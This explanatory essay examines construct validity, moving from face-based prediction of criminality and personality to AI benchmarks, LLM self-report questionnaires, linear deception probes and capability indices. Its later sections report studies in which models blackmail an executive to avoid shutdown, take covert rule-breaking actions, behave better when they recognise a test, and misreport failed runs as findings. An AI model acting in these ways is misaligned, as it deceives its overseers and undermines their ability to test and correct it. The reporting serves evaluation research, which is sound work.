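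Andrews and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who acts on a model's output has in effect accepted a causal explanation of it. They imagine a bank whose software recommends refusing loans to Black applicants. If the bank follows the advice, it assumes that something about these applicants makes them less likely to repay, and ignores the possibility that its own past discrimination produced the pattern. This argument is too strong as a general rule, because people can take an umbrella when a barometer falls without believing that barometers cause rain. But it does apply when the people using a model helped to create its data, as the bank did, or as police would if they used a classifier trained on their own arrests.

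### Kinds of evidence for validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted ideas about measurement from political science, education and psychology for machine learning. They begin with reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teachers' effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a measurement can be reliable and still wrong, so researchers also need evidence of construct validity. Five kinds of evidence are especially relevant to faces.

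*Content validity* is the degree to which a measurement covers all of the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with established measures of the same construct. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, received a low effectiveness score that conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. But agreement proves little if both measures have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other programs that count arrests, which could give its users a false sense of security.

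A measurement has *discriminant validity* if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of other constructs. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of social intelligence tests, whose scores correlated so highly with measures of mental alertness that researchers had trouble showing the tests measured anything distinct. With faces, the rival construct is often the impression a face makes, and a score that correlates more strongly with impressions than with personality should not be called a personality score. In *Interpretation of Appearance*, Wolffhechel, Fagertun and colleagues (2014) tried to predict both personality and first impressions from facial features. Their model could not reliably infer self-reported personality, but it was more reliable for first impressions.

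A measurement has *predictive validity* if it predicts something outside itself that the construct should affect or depend on. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from success on held-out data. In a held-out test, Kachur's team checked whether their model could predict the questionnaire answers of people outside the training data. To test its predictive validity, they could have checked whether people it scored high on conscientiousness paid their bills on time.

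Some American health programmes chose patients for extra care with models that predicted future costs, assuming that costs reflected needs. Ziad Obermeyer and others found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because unequal access to care had affected how much was spent on them. A model could therefore predict costs well and still be a poor guide to who needed care.

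*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts began to judge teachers by their scores, some teachers taught to the test. The psychologist Samuel Messick proposed this kind of validity in 1987, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) notes that its focus is very different from that of the other kinds. One could object that it is not a kind of validity, since harm does not make a measurement inaccurate. In some countries, for example, an accurate list of gay men would be more dangerous than an inaccurate one. Jacobs and Wallach reply that measurements change how people understand the construct itself. They also advise against using a measurement wherever the consequences would compromise values people want to uphold, which is good advice even if the issue is one of ethics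 rather than validity.

Jacobs and Wallach also include *face validity*, which means only that the results look plausible, as Wu and Zhang's averaged faces did to their students. Plausibility is weak evidence because stereotypes also look plausible.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists six similar aspects of validity from Messick's work. It says that practitioners are most familiar with predicting external criteria and would benefit from adopting the other aspects. Andrews and colleagues found that none of the studies they criticised had established construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach regard construct validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can settle it.

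### Before training a model

Researchers can turn these ideas into eight checks, the first three of which they can do before training anything. The first is to define the construct in a sentence and say what would count as evidence that a person lacks it. Safra's team would then have had to choose whether to measure how trustworthy a sitter looked or how much people trusted one another. The definition also determines which photographs are suitable. Wang and Kosinski argued that using people's own pictures made their study more true to life, which helps if the claim is about what dating profiles reveal but hurts if it is about facial structure.

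The next check is to audit the labels and find out who assigned them, what they knew, and whether they had seen the person's face. Andrews and colleagues write that this kind of model predicts "the judgment of the labeler". This describes arrests and convictions well, but not dates of death, which don't depend on anyone's judgement. An auditor should also verify a random sample of labels. If 6 per cent of all the labels are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one mistake about 95 per cent of the time. Nobody could have verified any of the labels in the autism collection described by The Transmitter.

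Researchers should then check whether the label coincides with the source of the data. If 1,000 photographs of people with some trait all come from a police database, and 1,000 of people without it all come from a website, a program can appear to detect the trait when it detects only the source. If it identifies the source correctly 96 per cent of the time, it will label 1,920 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, and its makers will report 96 per cent "accuracy". Testing it on held-out photographs from the same two sources will not expose the mistake.

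Suppose the makers use the police equipment to photograph 1,000 new people, half of whom have the trait. The program labels 96 per cent of them as having it. It classifies 480 of the 500 people with the trait correctly, but only 20 of the 500 without it. That is 500 out of 1,000, no better than tossing a coin.

Because of this problem, Bowyer and colleagues propose that reviewers reject any paper in which the data for different labels came entirely from different sources. A reviewer can usually apply this rule by reading how the researchers collected their data, without knowing anything about criminology or neural networks. The rule would have stopped both Hashemi and Hall's paper and Wu and Zhang's. Researchers already had warning of the problem, because about a decade earlier Torralba and Efros had shown that ordinary classifiers were surprisingly good at recognising which collection an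 image came from.

The weakness of the rule is the word "entirely". Suppose a share *q* of the photographs with each label come from that label's main source, and the rest come from the other one. The accuracy of the same source detector is then

0.96*q* + 0.04(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.9, this is still 87 per cent, and when *q* is 0.75, it is 73 per cent. Researchers could satisfy the rule by adding a few photographs from the other source and still get an impressive but meaningless result. Leuner's study would have passed, because a few of his gay users came from the same general dating site as the straight ones. He kept the names of the sites confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how the sites process pictures. A stronger rule would require researchers to report the AUC separately for each source. A program that recognised only the source would score about 0.5 in each.

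The rule could also be too strict for rare diseases if only specialist clinics have photographs of the patients. Researchers could often solve this by photographing healthy relatives or visitors at the same clinic.

### After training a model

Once a model works, its makers should try to predict the label from parts of the data that ought to be irrelevant. They can cover the face and train a classifier on what remains, or use only the average colour, the file size or the format. Leuner's grid of coloured squares and Dawei Wang's picture borders were such checks. Their success proves that the data contain other clues to the label, but it doesn't show how much the original model used them.

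A related check is to run the whole procedure on data for which the right answer is known. Andrews describes how Tara Chari and Lior Pachter did this with a popular method in biology. The method compresses measurements of thousands of genes into a flat picture so that researchers can look for groups of similar cells. When Chari and Pachter gave it a simple shape, the original shape was not recognizable in the resulting picture, which also contained groups that were not in the data. A team studying faces could similarly divide photographs of straight people into two random groups. If the classifier could reliably separate new members of these groups, something would be wrong with the procedure.

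The fifth check is an external test that includes people with and without the trait, which Wang and Kosinski's test on Facebook pictures did not. The source detector that Bowyer and colleagues built failed when they gave it a third collection of portraits. Passing is good evidence that a model doesn't rely on quirks of one camera or website. It is weaker evidence that the model detects anatomy, because people in both collections may follow the same fashions.

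Researchers should also compare the model with trivial baselines, the simplest methods that could produce a similar score. They could give everyone the more common label, predict politics from age, sex and ethnicity, or guess sexual orientation from the seven questions about eyeshadow, glasses and similar habits. The useful figure is how much accuracy the face adds to such a baseline. Even an improvement cannot show whether the extra information comes from bone, expression or a habit the questions didn't cover.

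### Rare traits and lucky results

The seventh check is to report precision, the share of positive results that are correct, at the base rate in the population where people would use the model. Wu and Zhang's figures gave a precision of 4.4 per cent. For half of the positive results to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7 per cent to about 0.32 per cent. Their 1,126 non-criminals were enough to give a respectable accuracy figure, but too few to show reliably whether a model had reached that rate, which would mean only three or four false alarms among them.

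The last check is to allow for the number of things the researchers tested. A result is conventionally "significant at the 5 per cent level" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a team tries to predict 18 personality traits from faces, and faces contain no information about any of them. The probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

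The McGill Office for Science and Society writer says that a model tested on 18 traits will do well on "a couple of them by sheer luck". That is a slight overestimate. With a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone would produce 0.9 false successes on average, and two or more only 23 per cent of the time. But a team would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one false success it could publish. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is only roughly true of personality traits.

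The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each of the 18 traits is then 0.05 / 18, or about 0.28 per cent, and the chance of any false success falls to just under 5 per cent, but the team will miss more weak but real effects. It could instead pick its most promising result and test that one alone on new people.

*Modern Physiognomy* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2016) studied 94 male and 92 female Chinese students. It did well on the earlier checks because the researchers photographed everyone themselves with the same camera against a white background and used standard tests of personality and intelligence. But they tried to predict 20 traits and intelligence, separately for men and women, using either the positions of points on the face, its texture or thumbprints. That makes 126 combinations, before counting the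 different prediction methods. If all were useless and the researchers judged each at the 5 per cent level, about six would appear to succeed by chance.

Qin and colleagues reported that their classifiers could reliably predict "rule-consciousness" and "vigilance". When they also considered a second analysis, which predicted exact scores, the reliable traits were "rule-consciousness" and "tension". One would expect the list to change if some of the successes were luck, although "rule-consciousness" appeared both times. The researchers acknowledged that predicting intelligence was difficult, "if not impossible".

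Comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance can show how many might be due to luck. *How smart does your profile image look?* (2016) compared thousands of numerical features of profile pictures with the intelligence of the people who used them. In one set of 2,048 features, 7.4 per cent, or about 152, correlated significantly with measured intelligence. Chance alone would produce about 102. Other sets had higher percentages. But in every set, more features correlated with how intelligent people looked to others than with their measured intelligence. In one set of texture features, 44.6 per cent correlated with perceived intelligence and 15.4 per cent with measured intelligence.

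Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial effects can be significant. In *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies* (2024), Kosinski compared face shape with 55 psychological scales in a sample of 170,241 people. Chance alone would make about three of 55 scales significant even if none were related to face shape. If everyone in such a sample had completed a scale, a correlation of only 0.005 would be significant, but it would be worthless for judging anyone. Researchers therefore need to report the size of an effect as well as its significance.

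### The cases and the checks

| Check | Cases it exposes | What passing cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the construct | Safra's portraits, Kabir's "abnormal" faces | That the quality affects the face |
| 2. Audit the label | Autism photographs, Hashemi and Hall, Wu and Zhang | That the groups are alike in other ways |
| 3. Compare label and source | Hashemi and Hall, Wu and Zhang | That people from one source present themselves in the same way |
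| 4. Use irrelevant parts of the data | Leuner, Dawei Wang | That no other unwanted clue remains in the face |
| 5. Run an external test | The source detector built by Bowyer and colleagues | That the model uses anatomy rather than a widespread habit |
| 6. Compare with trivial baselines | Wang and Kosinski's result for women | What the model's extra accuracy comes from |
| 7. Report precision at the base rate | Wu and Zhang, the iBorderCtrl lie detector | That the model measures the construct |
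| 8. Correct for multiple tests | Qin and colleagues | That a confound did not produce the result |

Kosinski's laboratory study of politics does well on most of these checks, but Andrews and colleagues propose that its model detected the tilt of the head. Tipping the head forward makes the chin look smaller and changes the apparent slant of the eyebrows, and they argue that these features distinguished liberals from conservatives. Kosinski's team had told the student participants to hold their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but the students may not have judged the angle exactly.

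Andrews and colleagues did not measure the tilt, so this is only a conjecture. The model's modest success with politicians' portraits does not rule it out, because liberal and conservative politicians may also hold their heads differently. The critics suggest repeating the experiment with a bite bar, a device neuroscientists use to keep a person's jaw still. An easier first step would be to estimate the angle of each head in the existing photographs and test whether the angle alone predicts politics.

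## Do tests of AI systems make the same mistake?

Many tests of AI systems make the same mistake, though usually in a milder form. Researchers give a model a set of tasks, count its successes and report the total as a measure of "reasoning" or "safety", often without showing that the tasks measure either. But maths problems have more to do with reasoning than faces have to do with criminality, so even a poor test usually provides some information. The risk of error is greatest in tests of safety, because safety is hard to define and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

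### How a benchmark resembles a face classifier

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model gets a point for each final answer that exactly matches the correct one. Reasoning is the construct and the number of matching answers is the proxy, as criminality and arrest were in Hashemi and Hall's study. Just as their network could have reached 97 per cent by recognising a camera, a language model can do well on GSM8K because its training data contained the same problems or very similar ones.

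The comparison is inexact in several ways, most of which favour the benchmark. A maths benchmark tests mathematical ability by having the model solve problems, while a face classifier infers criminality from features such as a narrow mouth. Anyone can check a sum, but labelling someone a criminal relies on the police and the courts. Researchers can also experiment more freely on a model than on a person. They can change the names and numbers in a problem and run it a thousand times. If the model succeeds only with the original numbers, it has probably memorised the answer.

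These advantages shrink as the quality being measured becomes more abstract. There is no answer key for whether a reply is "harmless", so researchers have to rely on people's opinions, as they did for whether a face looks trustworthy. Unlike photographs, benchmarks also have the problem that once they are popular, developers work to raise their scores on them, and the questions spread to web pages used as training data.

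### What 445 benchmarks measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a small OpenAI model to help reduce these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then checked those 522 by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

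One specialist reviewed each paper, answering a list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded. Forty-six papers had two reviews. Agreement between these averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of something that experts disagree on how to define or have hardly defined at all. Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53 per cent) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12 per cent took their questions entirely from data that was easy to get.

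Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 84 per cent. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the 4-point difference is about 3.8 points, so the second model's lead could easily be luck. If a paper reports only the two scores, readers may conclude that the second model is better.

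Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and show how GSM8K measures up to them:

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure nothing else | Arithmetic slips also lower the score, though its makers gave their own model a calculator |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
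| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since its makers wrote new questions |
| Prepare for test questions leaking into training data | No secret set of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with the spread of results |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | A comparison with other maths problems, but little on how they relate to logical reasoning in general |

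When other researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. The same kind of external test exposed the source detector built by Bowyer and colleagues. But GSM8K held up much better than the criminality studies. Bean and colleagues still consider it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths, and object mainly to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

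Their review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now grades individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed a batch of eight, verified one and found three flawed. It did not have enough information to judge the other four.

### Defining the concept before writing the test

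In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers borrow a procedure from political scientists, who have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. The procedure has four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe. The instruments are the questions, graders and scoring rules, and the measurements are the numbers they produce.

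Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups, and decides to count statements that liken a group to animals, objects or diseases. Members of those groups can read this definition and object that it omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". That objection would be harder to raise if the definition existed only in a grading program. Once everyone has had a say, the company can choose labelers for the chatbot's replies, write their instructions and add up the results.

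Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often build a test without first defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, had only broad definitions, so the online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Maths benchmarks also differ in their aims. One is meant to measure "problem-solving abilities", and another AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. Some maths scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

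*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, starts from the conclusion people want to draw from a test and points out that the same score can support one claim but not another. A maths score may be good evidence that a model can solve similar problems but weak evidence that it can reason in general. The criminality studies also went beyond their evidence when they drew conclusions about criminals from a difference between two collections of photographs.

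Others would change what researchers measure. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes judging an AI system by what happens to its users, including how well they perform later without it. By this standard, a tutoring program succeeds if pupils do better in an exam they take alone, regardless of how good its explanations look.

Comparisons of safety need the same care. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a tester who makes one attempt per harmful request will report about 5 per cent. A tester who makes ten independent attempts and counts any success will report

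1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent, for the same model. Using one procedure for every model would remove this difference, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A set of attacks written to defeat one model, for example, may make its rivals look safer than they are.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects 730 pieces of such advice from 52 studies, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity still receives limited attention in practice.

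### Personality questionnaires for language models

Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. For example, psychologists can use a personality questionnaire that asks people whether they keep their promises, because decades of research connect people's answers with what they do. A language model can fluently answer the same question, but that research did not include language models.

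*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questions with their behaviour in other tasks. The answers were stable but did not consistently predict the behaviour. In small and medium-sized models, the links between answers and behaviour that are found in people appeared about as often as expected by chance. In the most advanced models, they appeared only in scattered cases.

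One could reply that the fault lies with questionnaires written for humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary warnings. Each of 25 models answered the questionnaire 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which formed very reliable scales by the usual standards.

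Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour and had 151 people rate them. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was only 0.09. Long-windedness was a partial exception, at 0.40. Correcting for disagreement among the raters hardly raised the correlations for the other four scales.

He also asked other language models to judge the samples. On a scale called responsiveness, models' reports about themselves correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had used only AI judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The agreement might reflect ideas that language models share about how a good assistant behaves, just as people in Goring's day shared an idea of what a criminal looked like.

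*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence in favour of self-reports. When the questions were detailed and models answered them in the same session as the task, their answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. The Big Five traits did about ten times worse under the same conditions. But when the researchers moved the task to a separate session, the link with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, disappeared. The links with two other behaviours, one of them a measure of honesty, hardly changed. Some self-reports may therefore reflect a model's lasting habits, while others may only influence the rest of the conversation.

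A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without having any special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and had each model predict its own results. These predictions were no better than the model's answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves matched the model's results at least as well. These comparisons are the right kind of baseline, which the face studies often lacked. Models did consistently predict less harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves.

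Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the records no longer described the trained models.

### Classifiers that look for deception

Some researchers try to avoid relying on a model's words by examining its internal activity. They build a deception classifier much as Wang and Kosinski built their face classifier. While a language model reads or writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers. The researchers label some of these lists "honest" and others "deceptive", then train a logistic regression, called a linear probe, to separate them. Like the face classifier, the probe can use any difference between the two sets of examples.

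It is hard to label a language model's statements as lies, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and researchers have no independent record of what a model believes, if it believes anything. Many therefore tell the model to lie, which gives them clear labels. But safety researchers are worried about lies that nobody asked for, and a model that lies on instruction is doing what its user wants, like the volunteers whom psychologists told to misdescribe pictures.

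Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early classifier of this kind on true and false sentences about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), they reported average accuracies of 71 to 83 per cent on subjects left out of the training. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then ran a simple external test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), training such classifiers on plain statements and testing them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers did much worse. They may have learned more about which words usually go together than about which statements are true, and the original test sentences could not have revealed the difference.

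Later probes have passed harder tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples, including answers a model gave when told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in quite different situations, such as one in which the model hid insider trading from its managers, and the AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. This is far better evidence than a held-out test, because a probe that had merely memorised the wording of its training examples would be unlikely to score so well.

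The probe may be detecting something other than dishonesty, because an account of concealed insider trading also differs from ordinary office work in its subject. It could respond to talk of secrecy, to role-play or to the model's effort in making up a story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a suitable standard in its rubric for grading safety studies. To earn the top grade for construct validity, a study must distinguish its construct from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy, and address other explanations, such as memorisation or obedience to instructions.

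A stricter test would pair each lie with a similarly worded reply on the same subject that is an honest mistake, a line in a play or a truthful account of someone else's lie. Photographs of teammates would provide a similar control in tests for criminality. A probe that scored the lies and the other replies alike would be detecting something broader than lying.

The base rate matters here too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. If 100 in a million replies were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. It could still be useful for choosing which replies a person should read. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged it promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

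### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation is useful only if a model behaves in the test much as it does in ordinary use. A model with *test awareness*, the ability to tell the two apart, can behave differently in each. This ability does not require consciousness. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then, so the laboratory measurements were accurate but did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

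Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *h* of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, the evaluators will observe harm at a rate of

(1 − *a*)*h*

If *h* is 10 per cent and the model recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will observe harm in 2 per cent of them. If the next version has the same *h* but recognises 95 per cent, that figure will fall to 0.5 per cent. Testers would report that harmful behaviour had fallen by three-quarters, although users would see no improvement.

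By 2025, models could recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues mixed records of tests with records of ordinary use and asked models to sort them. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Several experiments suggest that this ability affects behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put their model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model may also be more likely to treat the situation as real when its reasoning leads towards blackmail.

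*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, provides more direct evidence. They trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it showed more awareness of being tested and more common if it showed less. The researchers could not rule out that the rate fell partly because the models had become better at recognising tests.

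Training can change both how a model behaves and how well it spots tests, so test awareness confounds comparisons between versions of a model. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations. They can also compare test results with the model's later behavior in use, though rare and serious harms may not appear there until it is too late. Counting how often a model mentions a test is a weaker check, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

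### Two models level on an index

Epoch AI's work on professional tasks gives a simpler example of a score that does not carry over. The group found that models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores on the index.

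*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models reached that standard on any task. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is another reason not to let them grade one another.

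Mantell and Stewart describe an earlier round of the test, in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help. GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher than Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two roughly tied on the tasks. So the index did not match the models' order on the tasks in either round.

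*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that benchmark results differ from performance at work because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and because developers sometimes train models for them. Averaging scores also hides models' different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

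A score from real work also needs interpretation. Hong and colleagues warn that 65 per cent does not mean that a model can do two-thirds of the job, because it may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The researchers also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the test concentrates on tasks that are still difficult for models.

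With so few tasks, some of the 17-point gap could be luck. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points, and two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in twenty. The tasks are also typical of one research group. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though it was weak at software engineering. Both rankings can be right, because "real work" is a construct too, and which model does it best depends on whose work is tested.

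One of the failures in October was a mistake about validity. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

### When a flawed benchmark can still rank models

Wallach and colleagues have met people who say that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". This is a reasonable defence if the aim is only to rank models. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer.

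Broad rankings do agree with other evidence. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored 160 in October, and the leading closed models scored 171. Open-weight models also did worse on Epoch's own work, struggling even with clearly defined tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both near the top of the main index, won 17 and 20 per cent of their games at the hardest level of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, while the other models tested won almost none. The game is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tried a sequel released in 2026, about which the models had less information, and the top models still did reasonably well.

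As AI systems have improved on benchmarks, they have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does freelance projects at least as well as a professional, as judged by humans. The best system managed 2.5 per cent when the index was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Some of this improvement came from better software around the models, but benchmarks would have predicted a change in the same direction.

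The defence is weaker for models with similar scores. An index depends on the assumption that one general ability underlies all its tasks, and *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that this is true "only approximately". If index scores had a correlation of 0.9 with performance at some job across all models, the index would rank two random models correctly 86 per cent of the time, by the formula used earlier for personality scores. Among leading models whose index scores are only a third as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.57 and the share of correct rankings to 69 per cent. The index could not show which of two models with the same score would do the job better.

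Small changes in a test can also change the ranking of the top models. Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, extended GDPval, a public benchmark of professional tasks. Of the five models Mercor lists, Fable 5 came last on the public version, with 78.6 per cent, and first on Mercor's extended version, with 65.3 per cent. The other four were within two points of one another on the public version, so their order there meant little.

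A model's score can depend on how testers connect it to the test. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, recorded 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it used its standard software and 99.9 per cent when it used a different connection to the model. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. A rival that scored 80 per cent would look much better or much worse than GPT-6 Astra, depending on which result a reader had seen.
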